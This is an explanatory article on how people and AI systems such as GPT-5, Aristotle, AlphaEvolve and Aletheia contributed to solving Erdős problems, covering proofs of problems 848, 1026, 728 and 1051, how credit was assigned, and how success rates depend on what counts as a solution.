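There is a good case for recording these results, because correcting a problem's statement saves other people from working on the wrong question. The counterexample to Problem 654 shows that anyone who works on it next should assume that no three points lie on a line. The proof for Problem 124 led people to separate two versions that had been confused since 1997. After the Nexus agent's first proofs on Problems 125 and 741, the wording changed from "density" to a more precise term, and the agent then solved the corrected versions too. Problem 728 also needed a corrected statement before its well-known solution. A model that tries hundreds of statements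 will find faults that a human reader skips over.

Counting partial results and answers to different questions as solutions is harder to defend. A count that includes them goes up when somebody splits a problem into parts or drops a condition when copying it, and carelessly stated problems are the easiest way to raise it. One reasonable objection is that Erdős did publish the easy version of 124 as a question, and nobody is known to have answered it before Aristotle. It would therefore be unfair to say that Aristotle solved nothing. But "solved Problem 124" wrongly implies that the harder question is also closed.

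Joseph Myers, another participant in Nguyễn's thread, proposed running an AI system on every Lean statement in DeepMind's collection and publishing its successes, its failures and, as a separate category, the misstatements it exposed.

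## Which problems did people and AI solve together?

According to Scientific American, models had in "many cases" combined known theorems in dialogue with mathematicians, but Howlett named none of these cases. In the recount of the January wiki, only two full solutions were of this kind and not already counted in another category. By September, however, the wiki listed 116 problems as collaborations.

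Four problems from around the end of 2025 show how differently people and AI could divide the work.

### Problem 848

A whole number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. Problem 848, from Erdős and András Sárközy, is about sets of numbers up to N in which ab + 1 is never squarefree for any members a and b, including when a = b. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because ab + 1 is then always a multiple of 25. They make up 4% of all numbers, and Erdős and Sárközy asked whether any such set can be larger.

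People had made progress on Bloom's site before anyone asked GPT-5. Van Doorn looked only at the case where a and b are the same, so the square of some prime must divide a² + 1. This is possible only for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. For each such prime p, two of the p² possible remainders work. Adding up these shares shows that the set can contain at most about 10.8% of all numbers, and Desmond Weisenberg noticed that the same argument gives 10.5%. Stijn Cambie then left a comment, which Sawhney used to write a prompt for GPT-5 Pro. In the prompt, Sawhney suggested that the existing argument counted some numbers more than once and asked for a proof that exploited this.

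After about 21 minutes, GPT-5 replied that a single unexpected member of the set severely restricts all the others, and this idea made the solution possible. Suppose the set contains some b whose remainder on division by 25 is neither 7 nor 18 (18 works as well as 7). Numbers with remainder 7 or 18 make up 8% of all numbers. If a is one of them, 25 cannot divide ab + 1, so the square of another prime must divide it, which happens for only about 37% of such a. That leaves 2.9% of all numbers. Among numbers with the other 23 remainders, van Doorn's argument without the prime 5 leaves about 2.5%. The total is roughly 5.5%, not far above the 4% target.

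GPT-5 also tried to finish the proof, but Sawhney and Sellke found "numerous errors" in the attempt and completed the proof themselves. If b is even, ab + 1 is odd, so 4 cannot divide it either, and the 2.9% falls to about 1.25%, which brings the total to about 3.8%. A set close to the maximum size therefore can't contain an unexpected even number. Sawhney and Sellke used similar arguments to rule out unexpected odd numbers and sets that mix remainders 7 and 18. They describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

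They also noticed that, more generally, the models suggested plausible strategies but often missed "obvious" examples that show those strategies fail. Sawhney and Sellke were not surprised, because mathematicians rarely write down why an approach fails.

The proof works only for sufficiently large N and gives no explicit threshold. The error terms in the published version shrink like 1/√(log N), and they must be smaller than the gap between 3.8% and 4%. By a rough calculation, that requires an N with about 80,000 digits, even if the hidden constant is only 1. Sawhney and Sellke did not try to make the error terms small, so a more careful proof would work for much smaller N, but somebody would still have to write it and then deal with all the values of N below its threshold.

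Whether 848 is solved therefore depends on how one states it. Sawhney and Sellke call it solved, but their statement of the problem includes "for all sufficiently large N", a restriction that the question on Bloom's site lacks. Bloom's *Erdős Problem #848* labels the problem "decidable" in a copy from 1 May 2026. Willems counts that label as unresolved, so the best-documented joint solution of 2025 would not appear among the status changes. A Lean proof exists, but it too covers only large N, according to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 848*.

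Another AI system, AlphaEvolve, contributed less to this problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that it easily found the set with remainder 7 but nothing larger. AlphaEvolve searches for good examples, so it could have disproved the conjecture by finding a larger set, but its failure to find one does not prove the conjecture.

### Problem 1026

The people who worked on Problem 1026 first had to decide what Erdős meant by it. In 1975 he asked for the largest sum of a rising or falling subsequence in a sequence of distinct numbers. A computer can find this sum for any particular sequence, so he presumably wanted a general bound, but he didn't say which.

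After Bloom added the problem to the site in the autumn of 2025, Weisenberg proposed a precise version. Tao later explained it as a game. One player splits a heap of coins into n piles in a row. The other may take any selection of piles whose sizes never go down, or never go up, from left to right. The problem is to find what share of the coins the second player can be sure of getting.

With two piles, the second player can always take all the coins. With three, the second player can guarantee only two thirds, because the first player can make the piles almost equal, with the middle one slightly smaller. Cambie extended this idea to nine nearly equal piles. If their sizes rank 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, 9, 8, 7 in order, the second player can take at most three piles, or about a third of the coins. In general, with k² piles, the first player can limit the second to a share of 1/k. Cambie computed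 the exact shares for up to nine piles and conjectured that with k² piles the second player can always get at least 1/k.

On 7 December, Boris Alexeev was running Harmonic's Aristotle on many Erdős problems. Aristotle proved Cambie's conjecture in Lean without further help, by turning it into a question about packing shapes into a box.

The argument can be pictured with squares. Each pile gets a square whose side is the size of the pile. The square's right edge is at the largest total that the second player could collect from a non-decreasing selection ending with that pile, and its top edge is at the largest total from a decreasing selection ending there. A later pile's square lies entirely to the right of an earlier pile's square if the later pile is at least as large, and entirely above it if the later pile is smaller, so the squares never overlap. They all fit into a square whose side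 S is the most the second player can take, so their areas add up to at most S². When k² squares have a total area of at most S², their sides add up to at most kS. The sides add up to the number of coins, so S is at least 1/k of the coins.

Within an hour KoishiChan had posted a different proof, based on a well-known theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres about rising and falling subsequences. When people then looked for earlier work, AI research tools found nothing, but an ordinary Google Scholar search turned up a 2016 paper by Jonathan Tidor, Victor Wang and Ben Yang that contained exactly this result. An AI tool later found that J. Michael Steele had made Cambie's conjecture in 1980.

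This settled the case of k² piles, but not the numbers between squares. The next day Tao used AlphaEvolve to search for the first player's best divisions of the coins. After an hour it had produced candidates for up to 16 piles, with shares that were clearly close to simple fractions. Tao worked out the fractions and found a complicated pattern, and Alexeev found a cleaner formula. For k² + 2a + 1 piles, where a is a whole number between −k and k, the share should be k/(k² + a). For seven piles, k = 2 and a = 1, so the formula gives two fifths.

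Alexeev also found divisions of the coins that limit the second player to this share. It remained to prove that the second player can always get it. Lawrence Wu connected the question to another Erdős problem, number 106, which is to find the largest total side length of n squares that fit without overlapping in a square of side 1. Baek, Koizumi and Ueoro (2024), in *A note on the Erdős conjecture about square packing*, had proved that for k² + 1 squares with sides parallel to the big square's, the total is at most k. An argument published by Iwan Praton in 2008 extends this to the other cases, giving a bound of k + a/k for k² + 2a + 1 squares. For seven squares the bound is 2.5, so the second player always gets at least 1/2.5, or two fifths, of the coins, as the formula predicted.

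All this took about 48 hours from Aristotle's proof. In a passage that Deleted User 968128 (2025) quoted in *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026*, a thread on the Lean community's chat site, Tao guessed that one or two mathematicians with simpler tools would have needed weeks or even months. Tao credited the speed to the variety of people, literature and tools. Aristotle's proof mattered even though its result was already in print, because the packing picture led people to the full formula.

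### Problems 367 and 871

AI had a smaller role in Problem 367, which, like Problem 935, is about the powerful parts of consecutive numbers. Erdős asked whether, for a fixed number of consecutive numbers starting at n, the product of their powerful parts is never much larger than n². A stronger version of the question is whether the product always stays below a fixed multiple of n².

In November 2025 van Doorn posted a disproof of the stronger version, but it depended on an identity he had not proved. Tao described what happened next in a post that dwohnitmok quotes in *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. Tao gave the problem to Google's Gemini Deep Think, which took about ten minutes to prove the identity and confirm the rest of the argument. Tao then spent half an hour rewriting the proof in more elementary terms. Alexeev used Aristotle to put the argument into Lean, which took two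 to three hours, and wrote the final statement by hand so that the tool could not prove something easier instead.

The main idea was van Doorn's, and the proof of the identity that Tao posted was no longer Gemini's. The weaker version of the problem remained unanswered. (Van Doorn's result also implies what Aletheia proved about Problem 935 a few weeks later, since the powerful part of a product is at least as large as the product of the powerful parts.)

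For Problem 871, AI improved an existing result enough to settle the question. A set of whole numbers is a basis of order 2 if every large enough number is a sum of two of its members. The question was whether such a set can always be split into two separate bases if the number of ways to write n as such a sum grows without limit as n increases.

Erdős and Melvyn Nathanson had shown that the answer is yes if the number of representations of n grows at least as fast as a certain multiple of log n. They had also constructed, for any fixed t, a basis that cannot be split although every large number has at least t representations. This did not answer the question, because a fixed minimum, even a million, does not guarantee that the number of representations keeps growing. The full solution modifies their construction to get a single set that can't be split even though the number of representations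 does keep growing.

Daniel Larsen later went further in *Three Questions of Erdős-Nathanson on Asymptotic Bases of Order 2* (2026), which considers three properties a basis can have: the number of representations grows without limit, the basis splits into two bases, and it contains a minimal basis, meaning one that stops being a basis if it loses any member. If the number of representations grows on the order of log n, the basis has the second and third properties. Larsen proved that for slower growth the three properties are independent, using a construction that proceeds through exponentially growing intervals.

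### Tao's four levels

In January 2026, Tao described a trade-off in which more AI involvement went with easier or less novel solutions. It has four levels. The first covers autonomous solutions, and the fourth covers papers by people who used AI only for secondary tasks. Problem 871 belongs to the second level, where AI modifies an existing solution, and Problem 848 belongs to the third, where AI supplies key steps in a longer collaboration.

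Problem 1026 spans more than one level. Aristotle's proof is typical of the first level, where people often found a very similar proof in the literature. AlphaEvolve's numerical search would be a secondary task on its own. The whole episode is closest to the third level.

Tao attributed the pattern partly to a selection effect, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Running an autonomous system on hundreds of problems is cheap, so people used such systems on the many obscure ones, which often have simple solutions. Harder problems needed someone to plan the overall strategy.

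Another reason to expect the pattern is that a problem reaches the third level only if the model fails to finish alone. If GPT-5 had made no errors after its good idea on 848, the same proof would have counted as an unusually good autonomous one. A better model can therefore move a problem from the third level to the first without any change in the mathematics, so "joint" is not a permanent property of a problem.

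### Who gets the credit?

The sources on Problem 848 credit different contributors. Bloom's database entry attributes the solution to Sawhney and thanks Alexeev, van Doorn and Weisenberg. It mentions neither GPT-5 nor Cambie, whose comment inspired the prompt. Sawhney's note credits van Doorn, Weisenberg and Cambie with "substantial progress". In their later write-up, Sawhney and Sellke also credit GPT-5 with a key step. None of these accounts is false, but anyone who searched only the database for AI solutions would miss this one.

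Bloom doesn't seem to follow a fixed rule for assigning credit. For Problem 1196, solved in 2026, his entry credits GPT-5.4 Pro and names Liam Price as the person who prompted it. Price told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from language models. The paper about the Problem 1196 solution has eight human authors, including Price, Barreto and Tao. OpenAI's paper on unit distances, by contrast, lists only "OpenAI" as its author.

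Author lists can also overstate AI's mathematical contribution. In *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, Alexeev and Mixon (2025) used the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} to disprove Problem 707, a conjecture for which Erdős had offered $1,000. Marshall Hall's example had already disproved it in 1947. A language model wrote the formal verification of the 2025 counterexample, and some versions of the paper list ChatGPT and Lean as authors, which the preprint server doesn't allow.

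"A lot of my recent papers should be mostly credited to AI," van Doorn told Quanta, explaining that the ideas were not his. He studies what the model produces, then simplifies and generalises it, and says his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. The papers belong mostly to AI if credit goes to whoever had the idea, but van Doorn has a good claim if it goes to whoever made the argument general and understandable.

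A count with one category per problem has to choose between such standards, and the choice changes how many of the four problems above are included. If any use of AI is enough, all four count. If the final proof must contain a mathematical idea that came from AI, 848 and 871 count, 1026 probably does because of the packing argument, and 367 does not. If the problem must also have a complete answer, 848 does not count either, although it has the clearest record of a new idea from a model.

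The second standard seems the most sensible for counting what AI contributed to mathematics, because it excludes routine help without requiring AI to have done everything. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to read the conversations with the AI as well as the proof. Sawhney and Sellke published their conversations, but many people don't publish theirs.

The database is unlikely to fill this gap. The user who started the thread about 1026 proposed adding AI tools to the site, including one to track who had contributed what, but Bloom declined. He wrote that people were welcome to use AI on the problems, but that he wanted to keep the site simple, as a "purely human benchmark".

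Without such a record, "AI-assisted" can refer to very different kinds of help. According to the acknowledgements in the paper on Problem 1196, ChatGPT wrote code for several of the pictures, looked for references, proofread the text and did numerical work, and GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of the main theorem. A paper whose authors used ChatGPT only for the pictures could also be called AI-assisted.

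## Which proofs were new and came mostly from AI?

Scientific American reported that in "at least two cases" a language model had constructed an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input, but it didn't say which problems. When the article came out, the obvious candidates were the eight that Feng and colleagues listed in the February version of their paper: 205, 281, 401, 543, 652, 728, 729 and 1051. Problem 281 can be ruled out because two older theorems together already answered it.

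The magazine's description combines three claims that need different evidence. Only a literature search can show whether a problem was unsolved. Judging whether an argument was new requires comparing it with earlier work, including work on other problems. How much people contributed depends on what they typed into the model and what they fixed afterwards. Most of the remaining seven proofs do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

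### Problem 728

Problem 728 is about factorials (n! means 1 × 2 × … × n). In a 1975 paper, Erdős, Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus asked how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. In particular, can the gap exceed a multiple of log n if a and b are each at least some small fixed fraction of n?

Taken literally, the question is trivial. For example, 4! × 11! divides 2! × 13!, so n = 2 allows a gap of 13. DeepMind's AlphaProof team noticed that any a larger than n works if b is one less than a!/n!. Requiring a and b to be at most n doesn't help much, because a = b = n makes the two sides identical and gives a gap of n.

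Erdős and his co-authors presumably meant a and b to stay clearly below n, say at most (1 − ε)n for some small ε. The Lean statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* instead excludes the trivial solutions by requiring the gap to lie between two chosen multiples of log n, so that enormous gaps don't count. According to a note there, Bloom's site was still displaying a trivial version.

After their mistake over Problem 333, Barreto and Price kept trying GPT-5.2 on other open problems. According to Quanta Magazine, Price asks a chatbot for a solution, pastes the answer into a new conversation for the model to check, and repeats this until the solution looks workable.

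*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* gives a day-by-day account of what followed. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the problem, but nobody was sure it was the one Erdős intended. People on the forum then agreed on what he must have meant and decided that Barreto had a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to the agreed version. The model replied that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle turned the new argument into a Lean proof.

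For a while, some people believed that a person had supplied a mathematical observation between the two attempts, which would have meant the proof was not autonomous. Barreto explained that this was a misunderstanding, and Tao vouched for the result. The forum seems to have counted a proof as autonomous if people told the model what to prove but not how to prove it. That seems reasonable, although the choice of statement mattered a great deal for this problem.

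### How the proof of 728 works

The proof considers only even n, written as n = 2m, and takes b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. If C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N, the condition on factorials is equivalent to C(m + k, k) dividing C(2m, m). For example, when m = 5 and k = 2, the two numbers are 21 and 252. Since 252 = 12 × 21, the product 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!.

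One number divides another if every prime factor of the first occurs at least as often in the second, so the proof can deal with one prime p at a time. Kummer proved that the number of times p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 101 in base 2, and adding 101 to itself takes two carries, so 2 divides C(10, 5) = 252 exactly twice.

The number of times a prime p divides C(m + k, k) is at most the largest number of times it divides any one of m + 1, m + 2, …, m + k. It is therefore enough to find an m for which every prime p produces at least that many carries.

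Primes p above 2k need no special treatment. If p divides m + i exactly J times, where i is at most k, then the last J digits of m in base p are all more than half of p. Each of these digits produces a carry when doubled, so there are at least J carries.

For the smaller primes, the proof uses a random m between M and 2M, with k a fixed multiple of log M. Suppose M is 10¹⁰⁰ and k is 230. In base 2, m has more than 330 digits, and doubling it takes about 166 carries on average. Among 230 consecutive numbers, the one with the most factors of 2 usually has only about eight. The largest prime that matters here is 457. In base 457, m has about 38 digits and doubling it takes about 19 carries, while the 230 numbers rarely include a multiple of 457².

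Things can still go wrong, because m may have unusually few large digits in some base, or one of the next k numbers may be divisible by an unusually high power of some prime. The proof bounds the number of bad choices for each small prime and adds up the bounds. When M is large enough, the total is less than the number of choices for m, so at least one m works for all the primes together. The multiple of log M was arbitrary, so the gap can be as large a multiple of log n as one likes. (Tao observed that the same argument allows far larger gaps, up to about e^(c√(log n)) for some small constant c.)

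Aristotle's Lean proof was hard to read, so Alexeev ran the tool again to simplify it. ChatGPT wrote a readable version, which Sothanaphan checked by hand and rewrote much of. Tao was more interested in the new ability to write and rewrite an explanation quickly than in the solution itself.

### What mathematicians already knew about 728

The closest precedents for the solution of Problem 728 are solutions to an exercise from Erdős, published in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik* in 1968. The exercise has a stricter condition than Problem 728, since a! × b! must divide n! alone. The 1968 solutions show that the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides C(2m, m) for almost all m, if k is a small enough multiple of log m.

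Anything that satisfies the stricter condition also satisfies the one in Problem 728, so the old exercise already gives suitable gaps for small multiples of log n. It can't give them for large multiples, because Erdős had proved that under the stricter condition the gap is at most a fixed multiple of log n. The extra factor (a + b − n)! in Problem 728 removes that limit, and the AI proof was the first known to use this.

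Pomerance's 2015 paper in the *American Mathematical Monthly* is closer in method. It proves that for any fixed k, the number m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. Like the AI proof, it uses Kummer's theorem and treats the digits of m as if they were random. Sothanaphan points out that in the AI proof, k grows with m and the divisor is a binomial coefficient instead of the single number m + k.

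Forum members asked Pomerance about the new proof. On 11 January he replied that a modification of his own argument, using a lemma identical to one in the AI proof, should give a similar result. His follow-up note shows that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for almost all m and every k up to e^(0.8√(log m)), which is much more than the problem required. Sothanaphan later matched the note's constants with ChatGPT's help.

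Pomerance took only days to extend an approach he had published more than ten years earlier, which suggests that the problem had stayed unsolved mainly because nobody had asked him. Tao's related explanation is that Erdős had formulated the problem incorrectly, and people had reconstructed a sensible version only in the last few months. The version that GPT-5.2 and Aristotle solved was therefore a few months old, although it came from a 50-year-old paper.

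### Problem 1051

Problem 1051 asks whether certain infinite sums are irrational, meaning that they can't equal a fraction of two whole numbers. It starts with a strictly increasing sequence of positive whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. The sequence has to grow so fast that the 2ⁿ-th root of aₙ eventually stays above some fixed number greater than 1. (Mathematicians say that the lower limit of these roots is greater than 1.) Must the sum

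1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

be irrational?

For a regular sequence, the answer can be obvious. If the numbers are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, the sum is 1/64 + 1/4,096 + …. In binary, this sum has a 1 in the 6th, 12th, 24th and 48th places, and so on, and 0 everywhere else. The digits never start to repeat, so the sum is irrational. With an irregular sequence, the digits have no such obvious pattern.

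The result would be false without the products in the denominators. In the sequence 2, 3, 7, 43, 1,807, …, each number is one more than the product of all the earlier ones. The sequence grows fast enough to meet the condition in Problem 1051, but 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/43 + … is exactly 1, a rational number.

Erdős and Graham asked the question in 1980 and wrote that the growth condition "should be enough". *Irrationality of Rapidly Converging Series* (Barreto, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviews what was known before Aletheia's solution. A theorem of Erdős covers sequences that grow somewhat faster. Hančl and Tijdeman had proved irrationality under additional assumptions about divisibility and about the size of each number relative to the earlier ones. Neither result covers every sequence in the question. Nobody had to repair the statement of the problem. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1051*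 defines the growth condition in Lean as Erdős and Graham did.

### How the proof of 1051 works

Aletheia's proof assumes that the sum is rational and derives a contradiction. It first drops enough terms from the start that all the remaining numbers are at least 2. This changes the sum by a rational number, so it doesn't affect whether the sum is rational. Call the remaining numbers b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, and suppose that the new sum is p/q. Let Pₙ be the product of the first n numbers, and let Rₙ be the sum of the terms from 1/(bₙbₙ₊₁) onwards.

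The tail can't be too small. It equals p/q minus the earlier terms, whose denominators b₁b₂, b₂b₃, …, bₙ₋₁bₙ all divide Pₙ. Multiplying Rₙ by qPₙ therefore gives a whole number. That number is positive, so it is at least 1, which means

Rₙ ≥ 1/(qPₙ).

This step is classical. Mathematicians often attribute it to Mahler, but Barreto and colleagues trace it at least to Fourier's proof that the number e is irrational.

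The tail can't be too large either. Because the numbers increase by at least 1 each time, 1/(bₖbₖ₊₁) is at most 1/bₖ − 1/bₖ₊₁. When one adds up these differences from k = n + 1 onwards, everything cancels except 1/bₙ₊₁. The remaining term, 1/(bₙbₙ₊₁), is at most half of 1/bₙ₊₁, since bₙ is at least 2. So

Rₙ ≤ 3/(2bₙ₊₁).

Together the two bounds imply that bₙ₊₁ is at most (3q/2) × Pₙ, so no number in the sequence can be much larger than the product of all the earlier ones. It follows that Pₙ₊₁ is at most (3q/2) × Pₙ².

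The growth rates therefore converge. If each product were at most the square of the one before, the 2ⁿ-th root of Pₙ could never increase. The factor 3q/2 allows small increases, but they shrink at each step and their total is bounded. The root also can't fall below 1, so it converges to a limit, which we can call L². Since bₙ is Pₙ divided by Pₙ₋₁, the 2ⁿ-th root of bₙ converges to L, which is greater than 1 by the growth condition.

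The original sequence could be arbitrarily irregular, but if the sum is rational, the sequence has to grow at a steady rate.

The contradiction comes from comparing exponents. For large n, Pₙ is roughly L^(2 × 2ⁿ), so the lower bound on Rₙ is roughly 1/L^(2 × 2ⁿ). But the first term of the tail is 1/(bₙbₙ₊₁), where bₙ is roughly L^(2ⁿ) and bₙ₊₁ is roughly L^(2 × 2ⁿ), so this term is roughly 1/L^(3 × 2ⁿ). The later terms are negligible, so Rₙ is far smaller than the lower bound. The written proof makes these estimates precise and ends with L² ≥ L³, which is false for L > 1.

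### Who did what on 1051

Five mathematicians graded the proof that Aletheia first produced, in December 2025. Four considered it correct, and the fifth marked it wrong because it justified an important step with the phrase "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply…". They argued about this and never agreed, so Feng and colleagues published a proof from another run of Aletheia that they had done for a different test. They changed "less than" to "less than or equal to" in one lemma of that proof and rewrote the text. Barreto formalized the solution in Lean.

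None of this counts as a human idea in the proof. But people picked the proof out from many wrong answers to other problems, then chose which output to publish.

The dispute also makes it hard to say whether 728 was the first autonomous solution, because Aletheia had answered 1051 about a month earlier. Anyone who agrees with the four graders could put 1051 first, but DeepMind didn't publish that result until the end of January.

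People and AI then generalised the result together. The first output used rough estimates, such as replacing 1.7 with 2, so Barreto and colleagues could see that a stronger theorem was possible. They relaxed the growth condition and extended the result to products of more than two neighbours. Gemini Deep Think suggested a further generalisation and proved it with Aletheia. The human authors found counterexamples that show the theorem's limits, weakened its assumptions again using an idea from an old paper by Erdős, and wrote the whole paper themselves.

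For the original sum, their theorem replaces 2 with the golden ratio, φ (about 1.618). The sum is irrational if the φⁿ-th root of aₙ grows without limit. If the roots only approach a fixed number, however large, the sum can be rational.

The comparison of exponents at the end of Aletheia's proof suggests why φ appears. If the exponents grew by a factor of t at each step instead of 2, the exponents 2 and 3 would become t/(t − 1) and 1 + t. The proof reaches a contradiction only if the second is larger, and they are equal exactly when t is φ.

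This follow-up is a joint result, so it shouldn't count as another autonomous one. It has since become a test for formalization tools. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a complete Lean version with 111 lemmas and theorems in 8,513 lines, after Aristotle had failed on the same paper.

### The other five candidates

The proof for Problem 652 relied most directly on a known result. The problem concerns n points in the plane, ranked from smallest to largest by how many different distances each has to the others. The points can be arranged so that the k-th count is less than some multiple of √n, and the question is whether the smallest possible multiple, αₖ, grows without limit as k increases.

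Aletheia took the k points with the fewest distances and drew circles centered on each of them through all the other points. There are fewer than k × αₖ × √n circles, and every point outside the chosen k lies on at least k of them. A 1998 theorem of Pach and Sharir limits how often a given number of points can lie on a given number of circles. Applied to these points and circles, it shows that αₖ grows at least as fast as the fourth root of k.

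Aletheia's citation was wrong, though. It referred to a "Theorem 2.1" in a 1992 paper that Feng and colleagues couldn't find, and used the exponents for lines instead of circles. They substituted the correct theorem, and the argument still worked. GPT-5.2 Pro later gave a similar solution using a theorem from 2021. So the problem was unsolved only in the sense that nobody is known to have applied either theorem to it.

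The solutions to problems 729 and 401 depend on the proof of 728. The question in problem 729 is whether the fraction n!/(a! × b!) can have only small primes in its denominator while a + b exceeds n by a large multiple of log n. Barreto and another forum member got a proof from ChatGPT and Aristotle on 10 January, and AI solved 401 the next day.

The proof of 728 produces more carries than it needs, and the surplus for a prime p is at least some multiple of log m/log p. Problem 729 lacks the factor k!, so its proof needs at most k/(p − 1) additional carries. Since k is a multiple of log m and p grows much faster than log p, the surplus is large enough for every prime above a certain size. In 729, the smaller primes may remain in the denominator. The same examples also solve 401, which limits how often those primes may occur in the denominator.

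*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* derives all three solutions from a single theorem, so the three solved problems should probably be counted as one mathematical idea.

The solution of Problem 205 seems to have borrowed from a heuristic argument, meaning a plausible but unproved one, that van Doorn had posted under the problem on the forum. Barreto, who was partly responsible for the solutions of 205, 401, 728 and 729, stresses that all four closely follow earlier human arguments. Turning a heuristic into a proof can be hard, but the proof of 205 did not take a new approach.

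That leaves Problem 543, which other people had solved with AI by the time Feng and colleagues published. Feng and colleagues class it as autonomous, but they don't mention it when discussing which proofs resemble earlier work.

The table lists the candidates from least to most reliant on known results, except for Problem 543, which is last because its relation to earlier work is unclear.

| Problem | Had anyone solved it? | Was the argument new? | What did people contribute? |
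|---|---|---|---|
| 1051 | No known solution, only related theorems | Largely, though the first step is classical | Selected the output, corrected a small error |
| 728 | Not for large multiples of log n | Close to Pomerance's method | Settled the statement, asked for a second attempt |
| 205 | No known solution | Similar to van Doorn's heuristic | Prompted the model; van Doorn had posted the heuristic |
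| 729 and 401 | No known solutions | Variations on 728 | Prompted the model and ran Aristotle |
| 652 | No known solution, but it follows at once from a theorem | No, an application of that theorem | Corrected the citation and exponents |
| 543 | No known solution | Not compared with earlier work | Classed as autonomous, without details |

The February revision that demoted Problem 935 kept all seven problems on the list of new autonomous results. Pomerance's note changed how original the proofs of 401, 728 and 729 looked. The other four have had less scrutiny. Few people will keep looking for an earlier solution to a minor problem once it is marked solved, so the lack of a known predecessor is weaker evidence of novelty for 205 or 543 than for 728, where several people searched hard.

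### Which two did the magazine mean?

The two proofs are most likely those of problems 728 and 1051. The article cites the January copy of Tao's wiki, in which 728 was presumably the one new AI solution. It also quotes Carlo Pagano, one of the mathematicians on the DeepMind project, and mentions the project's preprint. Anyone who had read that preprint would have known about 1051.

The "two" in "at least two" may instead come from Feng and colleagues' table of Aletheia's own results, which lists exactly two problems under "Autonomous Resolution", 652 and 1051. A reporter using that table might have added "at least" because of 728. Both readings include 1051, which is also the candidate that best fits the words "original and valid proof". If "original" requires a new method, 1051 may be the only one that qualifies. If it means only that nobody had written down a solution before, all seven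 qualify, and "at least two" was cautious.

### Was it a milestone?

Tao called the solution to 728 a milestone and "a demonstration of the genuine increase in capability of these tools". Unlike the claim about 333, it held up after a search for older solutions. The result also reflects well on the tools because Barreto was an undergraduate, Price had left college without finishing, and they used models anyone could pay for. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates instead of AI companies' own laboratories.

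The people closest to the results were more modest about the mathematics. Feng and colleagues wrote that none of their four new results would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They thought the right expert could easily have settled any of the problems, with the possible exception of Problem 1051, and that the problems were still listed as open because they were obscure, rather than difficult. Pagano told Scientific American that the Erdős problems "are not great in some sense" and that AI should also be tested on questions of broader interest. According to the article, no language model had yet contributed a proof that would attract much attention if a person had written it.

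These judgements are compatible, because Tao was describing the tools' abilities while Feng and colleagues were assessing the value of the answers. A machine that produces a correct, previously unpublished proof from a problem statement has done something new, even if the proof is easy. But Problem 728 is a weaker example than the attention it got suggests, because much of its method was already in Pomerance's paper. Problem 1051 is better evidence. The question was 45 years old and correctly stated, specialists had worked on closely related sums, and the solution led mathematicians to a stronger theorem that they thought worth publishing.

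## How many attempts failed, and how hard were the problems?

Tao's wiki can't be used to calculate a success rate, because a list of announced solutions doesn't show how many problems were tried. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and quote a 2026 lecture by Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Ten AI solutions look the same on a list whether they came from trying 20 problems or 1,000.

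Repeated attempts also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its runs. If 50 people each try it once, the chance that at least one of them gets a proof is about 64%. People post the proofs but usually don't report the failed attempts.

Companies have the same incentive. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture while testing a new model on what it called "a collection of Erdős problems". Epoch AI complains that the companies behind the most impressive results have disclosed little about how they got them. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and put the cost of each result at under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

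### Aletheia's 700 problems

Feng and colleagues give the fullest record of failures from before Howlett's article, and they emphasised their figures on Tao's advice. From 2 to 9 December 2025 they ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Its built-in checker, which assesses whether proposed solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose look right, passed 212 answers.

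People then graded the 212 answers the checker had approved. They could not mark 12 of them right or wrong, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 (about two thirds) were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had intended.

Those 13 include the five solutions found in the literature. After a February revision, only four results had no known predecessor. The table shows the rate under each definition of success.

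| What counts as a success | Answers | Share of the 200 graded | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Correct and answers the intended question | 13 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| The same, without literature finds | 8 | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, with no earlier solution known | 4 | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| The same, and settles the whole problem | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest, though all of them describe the same week of work. Which one to use depends on what the reader wants to know. The third column is the most useful for a mathematician deciding whether to read an answer that the checker has approved, since the other 488 answers never reach a reader. The last column is better for someone who wants to know how much of the list AI could deal with. A press release could truthfully say that AI was right 31.5% of the time,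 but that figure includes 50 answers to questions nobody meant to ask.

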